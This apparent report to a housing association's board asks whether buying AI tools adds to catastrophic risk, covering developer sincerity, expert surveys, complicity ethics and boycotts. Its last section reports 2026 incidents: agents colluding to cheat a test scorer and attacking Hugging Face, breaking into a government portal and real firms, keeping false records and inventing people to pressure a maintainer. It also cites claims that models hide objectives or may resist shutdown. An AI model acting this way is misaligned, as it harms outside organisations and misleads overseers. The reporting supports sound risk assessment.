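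The six-week training delay got more attention and is harder to assess. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

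The Tech Trenches blogger objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous, so even this critic accepts that there was some delay. The delay may have cost Anthropic little, though. It kept selling its existing models during the delay, and better protection against the theft of its weights would be worth having even if AI posed no danger to anyone.

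Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, but the rise gives the board almost no evidence of what the delay cost. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. Investors had also been able to read about the delay for five weeks. The Tech Trenches blogger is therefore too quick to conclude that investors saw no cost in it.

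Anthropic's other measures are smaller or even harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objects that the company did more than delay, citing the researchers it moved to safety work, but these hundred or so staff are about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones does not cover safety work, and Amodei does not say that anyone outside the company will check it. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but thezvi notes that he never explains how the company would find that out.

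OpenAI also gave up a product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But a company would also hold back a model that was too unreliable to sell, so this is weaker evidence of fear than it appears. OpenAI has not yet had to give up anything to keep its November promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing human control, because the promise has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcer.

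None of these acts seems five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Holding back Mythos might be two or three times as likely, and the training delay closer to 1.5 times, the ratio for an ordinary warning. These are judgements, and another reader could reasonably go higher. It also matters which danger an act is evidence of. Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve, which suggests that it fears what customers might do with them, a different fear from the models killing everyone.

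### What investors heard and what the public heard

If Amodei's public warnings were only for show, we would expect Anthropic to sound different when addressing prospective investors, and in some respects it did. After reading the prospectus closely, thezvi found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical matter. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

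The largest difference concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei told the public that it was the reason for his proposed speed limit. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that the same loop was the core of its business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. These positions are compatible, because a company can sincerely want a speed limit for everyone and still move fast until there is one. But a customer should expect Anthropic to follow the business plan until a law changes it.

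In other respects the prospectus is more alarming. Nolan reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". CBS News adds that the company raised the possibility of models resisting shutdown or using blackmail. Legal caution could explain the passage, but it is hard to see how marketing could, since telling a hospital that the safety tests may be getting less reliable would not help to sell it Claude.

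### Why sincerity would not settle it

Even if much better evidence had made the board certain that the developers believed their own warnings, it would still need to know how often people like the developers are right before it could use that belief to judge the danger.

Suppose informed developers would come to believe in the danger 80% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it is not, since clever people are often wrong about technology that nobody has built yet. Their belief is then only twice as likely if the danger is real, so it would raise a board's estimate of the danger from 5% to just under 10%. If a developer's sacrifice is evidence only of what the developer believes, no sacrifice, however large, could raise the estimate further. A ratio of five would require developers who rarely come to believe in a danger that is not real. The board therefore needs to find out whether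 people who neither build nor sell the technology have reached the same view.

### What people outside the companies think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The lead researchers, based mainly at the University of Queensland and MIT, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. It covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one in which they had expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be by 2030.

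If organisations and governments took no additional precautions, the panel put the average chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

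These numbers refer to a different event from Hubinger's 10%, so they don't support it. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A computer worm that killed no one could qualify through financial losses alone. The 24 figures also can't be added up, because one disaster might count under several headings.

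Saeri and colleagues report that 163 of the 826 people whose invitations they could track completed the survey, and that others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. The experts also disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the results. Some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI. Despite these limitations, the study is good evidence that worry about AI catastrophe extends well beyond AI companies' executives.

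Forecasters with a record of accuracy are much less worried than specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between experts on various threats and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events. The results, published in 2023, put the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Weeks of argument did little to close the gap. The institute later checked the shorter-range predictions and found that both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for simply adopting the superforecasters' estimate, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can misjudge the speed of a technology and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

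The gap between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts' matters more than any argument about Anthropic's motives. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of five would move a board from the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1.9%, or from the experts' 3% to about 13%.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at one of the companies, Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist its researchers.

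This is the best outside support for Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But METR measured speed, and developing more capable models faster is dangerous only if those models are hard to control. METR also called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see more than they could a year ago, but the company still decides what they see.

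### The case against extinction

The board can weigh the sceptics' arguments without knowing any computer science. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is a sceptical response to the one-sentence statement of May 2023. One of its four writers is a vice president at Google, so a person's commercial interest in AI doesn't predict which side they will take.

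They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, hunt them or change their environment, which are the ways one species has wiped out another. AI depends on humans to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations, and a superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to keep us alive. Killing everyone would make sense for it only after machines had taken over the whole supply chain. That would take a long time, partly because robots improve much more slowly than software, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

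These checkpoints are the strongest part of the essay, but they depend on somebody noticing the danger and being willing to stop, and Anthropic has told investors that it may become worse at noticing. An AI's dependence on human workers also would not protect everyone, because a system that needed power-station engineers would not need the housing association's tenants. The essay is least convincing on manipulation. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI might talk people into doing its physical work, and propose training the public to spot manipulation, much as employers train staff to spot phishing emails. That may be enough against today's systems, but it is hard to believe it would work against a system far cleverer than the people it was deceiving.

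They also compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely it is. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who says the mere possibility of extinction should override everything else, but not to Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk is far from negligible.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, at least where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations will want to see it succeed at minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, arguing that people still decide what it may control, however capable it becomes.

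Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on organisations being careful, and Jonathan Zhang complained that companies deploying agents are not. A frontier developer that uses AI to build better AI also does not have to wait for hospitals and landlords to adopt it, and METR's review suggests that developers already use AI this way to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone still has to give a cleverer model in a laboratory something to control. In the association's case, the board would be giving it control of the payments system.

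### Where this leaves premise 1

For catastrophes short of extinction, the board has good reason to accept premise 1 even if it doesn't trust Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the odds high enough to concern any government, and even Richards and colleagues grant that flawed and not very intelligent AI could accidentally kill millions, for example if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

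Informed people's estimates of the risk of extinction run from well under 1% this century to more than 10% in the next ten years. A board would not resolve that disagreement with a month of reading, because people who have spent their careers on the question have not resolved it. Hubinger's figure is towards the upper end of the range. The board member can reasonably believe it, but he can't present it to his colleagues as a scientific finding.

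More essays from chief executives should barely change how far an organisation believes their warnings, but a full report from outsiders who had seen everything could raise or lower that belief a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that neither has yet given them quite that much, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

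## Whether an organisation's custom adds to the danger

The board member who wants the housing association to refuse all three deployments still needs a value for *c*, how much the purchase adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured *c* for any customer. But we can look at what a customer gives a developer and ask how much of it could help build a more dangerous model.

### What a developer gets from a customer

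If Anthropic supplies the model and A costs an assumed $30 a month for each of the association's 400 staff, the association would pay $144,000 a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to its amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Four quarters at that rate would make $67.8 billion, so the association would supply about two millionths of Anthropic's annual revenue.

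The share could be slightly larger. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* notes that Anthropic has historically counted the full price of sales made through cloud partners as revenue, although it does not keep all of that money. But no plausible correction would make a share of two millionths large enough for anyone at Anthropic to notice.

Revenue helps to pay for training. Computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic $10 billion in the third quarter, or about 59 cents for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Part of that spending goes on answering customers' questions, and the other 41 cents help to pay for everything else, including the staff who work on safety. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments fall due in the twelve months from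 the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A developer that lost most of its customers would have to borrow a great deal, sell more shares or train less.

Losing one customer, by contrast, would leave Anthropic with slightly more capacity for training in the short run. By the end of June, before its share sale, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held almost $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. It must also pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power "regardless of actual usage", so if the association refused A, Anthropic would have the same chips and slightly fewer letters to draft with them. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it took on $5 billion of extra capacity at higher short-term prices.

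Some campaigners worry more about data than about money. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* tells people on the free version to delete the app because "your conversations still feed the machine". That is a reasonable worry about personal accounts, but business contracts commonly forbid the developer to train on a customer's text unless the customer agrees. The association should check that its own contract does. If so, its letters about boilers will contribute very little to Anthropic's training. Banning A might give developers more data, because housing officers who turned to personal accounts would lose that protection.

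A customer also helps a developer to impress investors. A commenter on *What would stop you from paying for an LLM* guesses that subscribers are valuable mainly as evidence of growth and willingness to pay, more than for the money itself. Investors do watch demand. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that investors cut their year-end revenue forecasts to about $74 billion after Anthropic revealed at a meeting that its quarterly growth had slowed to 45%. Some also lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion.

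At $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about $22 for each dollar of yearly revenue, so A would add some $3.2 million to Anthropic's value on paper. That is two millionths of the total, and Anthropic could spend it only by selling shares. The association would make a slightly larger proportional difference to the published number of customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Anthropic had more than 11,900 of them, and A would add one. One in 11,900 is about 40 times the association's share of revenue, but it is hard to imagine one more large customer persuading an investor who wasn't already persuaded.

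The association might also influence similar landlords, but about 4,700 organisations would have to turn down a contract of this size to remove 1% of Anthropic's revenue. There is little evidence that refusals spread among organisations in this way. Adoption may spread more easily, because a finance director can show visitors the savings from C but cannot show them a catastrophe that refusal prevented.

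Of the ways a customer can add to the danger, dependence is the one its spending measures worst. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers together were spending around nine times what they had spent a year earlier. Customers who build their work around a model have a reason to oppose any rule that might shut it down. In June Anthropic did abruptly suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored them several weeks later, according to Hindustan Times (2026). A landlord that could no longer pay its plumbers without C would want the model back quickly, whether or not it was safe.

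On this route C is worse than A, even if it costs less, because an officer who loses a drafting assistant can still write the letter herself. One landlord's lobbying would be very unlikely to decide whether a government could halt a model, but thousands of dependent organisations might make the government hesitate.

### Turning the subscription into lives

To convert $144,000 into a number of deaths, the board would need to know how the chance of extinction changes when a developer earns less, which nobody knows. The calculation here assumes, purely for illustration, that 1% less revenue for Anthropic lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

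The association supplies 2.12 millionths of the revenue. On the assumed slope, the fall in risk is one-tenth of the fractional fall in revenue, so refusing A lowers the chance of extinction by 0.212 millionths, or about one in 4.7 million. Multiplied by eight billion people, that gives roughly 1,700 expected lives, meaning the average number saved if the association made the same choice in many worlds. A single housing officer's seat would lead to about four expected deaths a year. If the board believed this, it could stop discussing the savings from A, because nothing a drafting assistant does for a landlord could justify those deaths.

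The revenue figure in this sum is real and the population is roughly right, but the slope is invented, and the answer is proportional to it. If the true slope is a thousand times smaller, refusal saves 1.7 expected lives. If it is a million times smaller, refusal saves about one six-hundredth of an expected life, which is less than a landlord could save by fitting a smoke alarm.

The invented slope may also be too steep. Extended in a straight line, it implies that removing all of Anthropic's revenue would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. That is all of Hubinger's 10%, which would mean that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers add no risk. Risk need not follow a straight line, but anyone who keeps the figure of 1,700 should explain why each extra dollar of Anthropic's revenue would add so much risk.

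It is just as uncertain whether turning Anthropic down would save lives or lose them. Suppose the association buys instead from a less careful developer, whose revenue adds twice as much danger per dollar. Leaving Anthropic would prevent 1,700 expected deaths, but paying the rival would add 3,400, a net increase of 1,700. The association would prevent the full 1,700 only if it spent the money on something other than frontier AI, such as repairs. A board that thinks the money matters could also buy only 100 seats, for the officers who write most of the letters, which would cut the payment by three-quarters.

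Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does a similar sum for OpenAI's release of GPT-5. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not rule out a release on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed method. His sum also concerns a developer's decision to release a model, which could much more plausibly carry a one-in-a-million risk than a landlord's subscription could.

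### When each purchase is too small to notice

Philosophers have argued for decades about harms that many people cause together but no one seems to cause alone. Lately their main example has been buying chicken. The puzzle is hardest for consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. If my purchase changes nothing, they seem unable to object to it, even when everyone's purchases together do something terrible.

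Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers with the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers make no difference to his order, but every 25th purchase triggers another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. In expectation she causes one more chicken to suffer, the same as if the butcher had ordered a single chicken to replace hers.

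The same reasoning applies to computing power. Suppose Anthropic buys it in blocks of $10 billion and adds a block each time its yearly revenue grows by that much. The association's $144,000 then has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of triggering a new block, so its expected effect is $144,000 worth of computing power. So a small customer cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it will almost certainly make no difference.

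Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that shoppers usually know more than Kagan allows. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Everyone knows that sales are nowhere near that threshold, so one more purchase has practically no chance of making him print more. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, which absorb the signal from one shopper. He adds that producers may barely react to a signal that does get through. Cattle ranchers, for instance, tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow, regardless of tiny changes in the price of beef.

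The T-shirt case fits AI badly, because investors had to revise their forecasts of Anthropic's revenue by tens of billions of dollars this autumn, so nobody can be confident that the company is far from its next decision to buy chips. The ranchers' case fits better, because how much a frontier developer trains probably depends on what its rivals are doing and how much investors will lend it, as well as on its sales. Anthropic told investors that it had materially cut its sales to developers who use its models' answers to train their own. Business Standard puts those sales at 5% to 7% of revenue, and total revenue still rose by 45% that quarter. So Kagan seems right that the association should count a small chance of a large effect, and Budolfson seems right that the expected effect may be much smaller than the sum spent.

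Budolfson's argument is awkward for anyone who uses it as an excuse. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, points out that a buffer big enough to absorb one person's refusal may also absorb the refusals of everyone likely to join in. In that case the group has no more reason to refuse than the individual has, and the puzzle of why they differ disappears. Anthropic's cash is a good example. The 4,700 contracts that make up 1% of its revenue are worth $678 million, about 0.5% of the money it held in June. If that cash makes one landlord's refusal pointless, it may make a fairly large boycott pointless too, at least for a year or two.

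Kagan rejects dividing blame by contribution, so that whoever supplies two millionths of the money bears two millionths of the blame. A share of the total does not show what would have happened without one contributor. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, when four of them would have been enough. Sharing the credit equally gives each rescuer five lives, which would seem to justify the fifth in joining in rather than saving a stranger who will otherwise die. But the other four would have saved all 25 anyway, so by joining them the fifth lets the stranger die without saving anyone else.

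Other philosophers doubt that a person has to make a difference at all. In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened without it. Roughly, the act must be able to play a part in causing the outcome, and there must be a real possibility, when the person acts, that the outcome won't happen because there are too few such acts. A vote can help to win an election in this sense even if the candidate wins by thousands.

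For the association, the outcome would be something like a slower and safer race between developers. Refusing A could help bring this about only if customers' refusals could plausibly slow the race and it might otherwise fail to slow because too few customers refused. Both conditions look doubtful at present, because there is no large movement of organisations to join. Walsh, who compares Kagan's and Nefsky's positions in a student journal, accepts that individuals can contribute in Nefsky's sense but denies that this obliges them to change their behaviour. Walsh holds the collective responsible for reducing a collective harm, which for AI would presumably mean governments.

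Christopher Kutz's view is the furthest from Kagan's. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference each of them made. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew more or less would hardly have changed the destruction. Kutz thinks each crew member is still accountable for it.

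This is the only argument the board member could make without relying on *c*. Budolfson objects that someone whose purchase makes no difference to a firm's income has not supported the firm. That objection is stronger for chickens, where a supermarket and a wholesaler stand between the shopper and the farm. The association would pay Anthropic directly, giving it $144,000 that it would not otherwise have.

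But paying a company does not in itself mean taking part in everything it does. Unlike the bomber crews, who meant to bomb Dresden, the association means only to answer letters. The board member would have to show that building frontier AI is wrong and that buying a by-product of it counts as joining in. If he succeeded, his colleagues could fairly ask whether the same objection applies to the association's other suppliers. Microsoft is a significant customer of Anthropic, so a landlord that refused A on grounds of complicity would also have to explain why it still used Microsoft's word processor.

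### People who refuse to pay

*Cancelling GPT subscription* (adekcz, 2024) puts the abstainers' case most clearly. Its pseudonymous writer, who had acted on that case, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Adekcz concedes that $20 a month is very unlikely to lead to an unsafe AI, but argues that the money definitely helps OpenAI a little and that the possible harm includes extinction. By this logic, paying might be "by far the most horrific act" that many people regularly commit.

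It is also the same calculation as the one that gave 1,700 lives, but without the numbers, and it is missing the slope too. adekcz's second reason does not depend on that calculation. adekcz no longer trusted OpenAI to behave well when it mattered, because several waves of safety-minded staff had left and the company had dissolved the team working on how to control superintelligence. A customer can reasonably refuse to deal with a supplier it does not trust, but it can still buy from others. *Boycott OpenAI* (2024) says its writer felt comfortable paying Anthropic for Claude.

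Some people who are just as worried about AI think that boycotts waste effort. A commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* believes that giving up a product generally hurts the user much more than the company, and that donating less than $1 a month to AI safety organisations would offset a ChatGPT subscription, but admits to offering no justification for either belief. For 400 seats, the offset would cost under $4,800 a year, which is cheap if it works. However, the board would be spending tenants' rents on AI research, and might struggle to explain how that helps to provide housing.

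Within a day of Hubinger's estimate, Gary Marcus called for a general boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). He says that the developers are by their own admission doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and have no serious plan for the risks. He is worried about catastrophes short of extinction, such as engineered diseases, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He would lift the boycott if the developers reformed, and he does not object to older kinds of AI, such as route planners. A, B and C all run on the kind of model he objects to, so joining his boycott would mean refusing all three. He is trying to recruit the public, so the objection that one customer makes no difference does little to weaken his case.

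The largest actual boycott, QuitGPT, began in February 2026 and had other motives. It objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president and to American immigration authorities' use of the company's technology, according to Futurism's *Campaign Urges Users to Quit ChatGPT Over OpenAI's Support for Trump and ICE* (2026). Its organisers also complained of recklessness at the company and harm to users' mental health. Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) could not verify that number, and notes that the campaign encouraged people to move to Gemini or Claude. Much of the money that left OpenAI would therefore have gone to other frontier developers.

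KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that by March the organisers claimed 2.5 million supporters. That total included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. By October OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year, several times its 2025 revenue. It might have grown even faster without the boycott, but nobody has shown this.

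The Irish Examiner column argues that successful boycotts, such as those of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, were narrow and easy, with one clear target and plenty of good alternatives. A boycott over the risk of extinction would have to target every frontier developer, so a customer who switched from one to another would achieve nothing.

No charity, council or company appears to have publicly refused AI tools because of the risk of extinction. The campaign website *Do not accept* bases its case on that risk, but its model for stopping the AI race is the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Some organisations may have refused quietly. If the association refused A on these grounds, it would apparently be the first to say so publicly, which might attract more attention than $144,000 could buy. It might equally get only a brief mention in the housing trade press and lead no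 other organisation to refuse.

### Buying from the more careful developer

Customers might also add to the pressure on rivals to copy a responsible practice, which Amodei's November essay calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence comes mainly from hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers have the same effect only "sometimes", and he gives no example.

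The Race to the Top works best when the careful company is ahead, Amodei admits, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Buying from Anthropic might therefore make its rivals both more careful and faster. The association would need to know which effect is larger to say whether its custom lowers the danger, and Amodei can offer only his own company's record as proof.

The best public test came in early 2026, although it concerned military uses of AI. Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Consumers then rewarded Anthropic, and Claude climbed to the top of Apple's App Store. But OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. Its chief executive said the contract contained "technical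 safeguards", which may show some pressure to match Anthropic, but making the deal was the opposite of following Anthropic's example. The dispute also showed that customers can push for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did, and the Pentagon is a much bigger customer than any landlord.

In *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, Raffaele Ciriello doubts that switching supplier achieves much, even as a protest against military use. He notes that Claude was reportedly used in American operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that a few corporations now run the infrastructure behind everything from supermarket logistics to warfare. He goes too far in concluding that a customer might as well stay with "the devil you know", since suppliers can all be compromised and still differ. But a board that chose Anthropic believing it was harmless would be mistaken.

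Developers sometimes copy one another's safety measures. In one fairly clear case, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's September essay. But the promise came during a public alarm, and there is no sign that customers had asked for it.

The wider record is poor. *Do not accept* cites the AI Safety Index of July 2026, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded the main developers. None scored above C+, and the best grade for preventing catastrophe was C−. Four companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Anthropic, one of the four, dropped its promise, arguing that it made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. In that instance, competition had lowered the careful company's standards towards those of the others. The institute may well grade harshly, but a strong race to the top should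 have produced better grades by now.

Customers seem to put much more pressure on AI companies over price than over safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut their prices to compete, and Mint reports that some developers are leaving both for cheaper, openly published models that anyone can run. Sales figures don't show whether a landlord chose Anthropic for its safety practices or for the quality of its models' writing.

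The association can make its reasons visible by doing what Amodei asks of recruits. It could ask every bidder for A whether outside evaluators can inspect its safety controls, give the answer some weight in scoring the bids, and tell any losing bidder if its answer was the reason it lost. This adds perhaps a page to the tender and does not depend on any estimate of *c*. It is worth doing if the association wants a drafting assistant anyway, but "sometimes" is too weak a reason to buy one it doesn't want.

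## Whether the feared behaviour reaches ordinary organisations

The association cannot quantify its contribution, but it can learn a good deal about its exposure from published accounts of recent incidents. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had asked them to do, and the companies and agencies involved reported what happened.

Warnings about loss of control mostly concern three kinds of behaviour. An agent may act outside its authorised scope, meaning the actions, data and systems it has permission to use. It may pursue a score at the expense of the score's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a program that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. Finally, an agent may misreport by inventing a figure or hiding a mistake.

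Each of these has an ordinary equivalent at a landlord. C might change a tenancy record when its task was to pay a plumber. It might mark unfinished repairs complete because the association counts completed repairs, or report that an invoice matched a job when it didn't. Failures like these rarely make the news, so most of the published evidence comes from more dramatic cases.

### The incidents of summer 2026

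The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had tried to keep the agents used in the test off the internet. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

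The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject it. They were mistaken, and the attack did not improve their scores. One agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but then prioritised the goal.

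There is less evidence of misreporting. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, but Greenblatt says the ones the investigators saw were easily noticed trials, and that the agents rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but the agreed terms excluded how well its safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion went, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's account of both.

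In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, a task much closer to office work than a hacking test is, and it broke in after the portal refused it some information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

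The prime minister complained more about the delay. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI first notified Services Australia about twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email to an address for public tip-offs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident almost a month before the company sent it. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for another day and a half.

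After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other and left the access open. In the worst incident, Claude took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

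Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude mostly treated its targets as part of the exercise. That judgement is too lenient on Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest of the three models stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

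So an agent can do harm because it has misread its situation. The association would be wise to remember this when it moves C from trial invoices to real ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded worse behaviour in a much smaller sample. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

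### Why 8% is not a rate for customers

AISI's rate would imply about 400 unsanctioned actions a year across C's 5,000 invoices. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 would imply about one every five years. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, and neither can be used to predict what C would do.

Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet. The choice of model also matters. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. Mythos 5's nine runs are not independent evidence, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

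More importantly, the testers had removed protections that customers normally get. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards in July, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Anthropic ran Claude without its filters and monitoring, but with its safety training intact. Anthropic says its commercial safeguards would have blocked what happened. It has an interest in saying so, but AISI, which sells no models, also says its test conditions do not reflect how the public gets the models.

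The tasks were also unusual. All these agents except the one researching medical spending had instructions to break into something, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. AISI also thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some of its agents broke them even when they had instructions for solving the task properly.

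Nobody will ask C to break into anything, but it will meet impossible tasks, such as an invoice with no matching repair, and it will already have access to the payments system. The safeguards that Anthropic mentions are meant to prevent misuse such as hacking, so they may well stop C from attacking a stranger's server. They may not stop it from paying a plumber for a repair that never happened, because that looks much like a legitimate payment. So 8% is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of how often C would attack outsiders, and it doesn't measure how often C would make less noticeable errors inside the association.

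### The same faults in ordinary work

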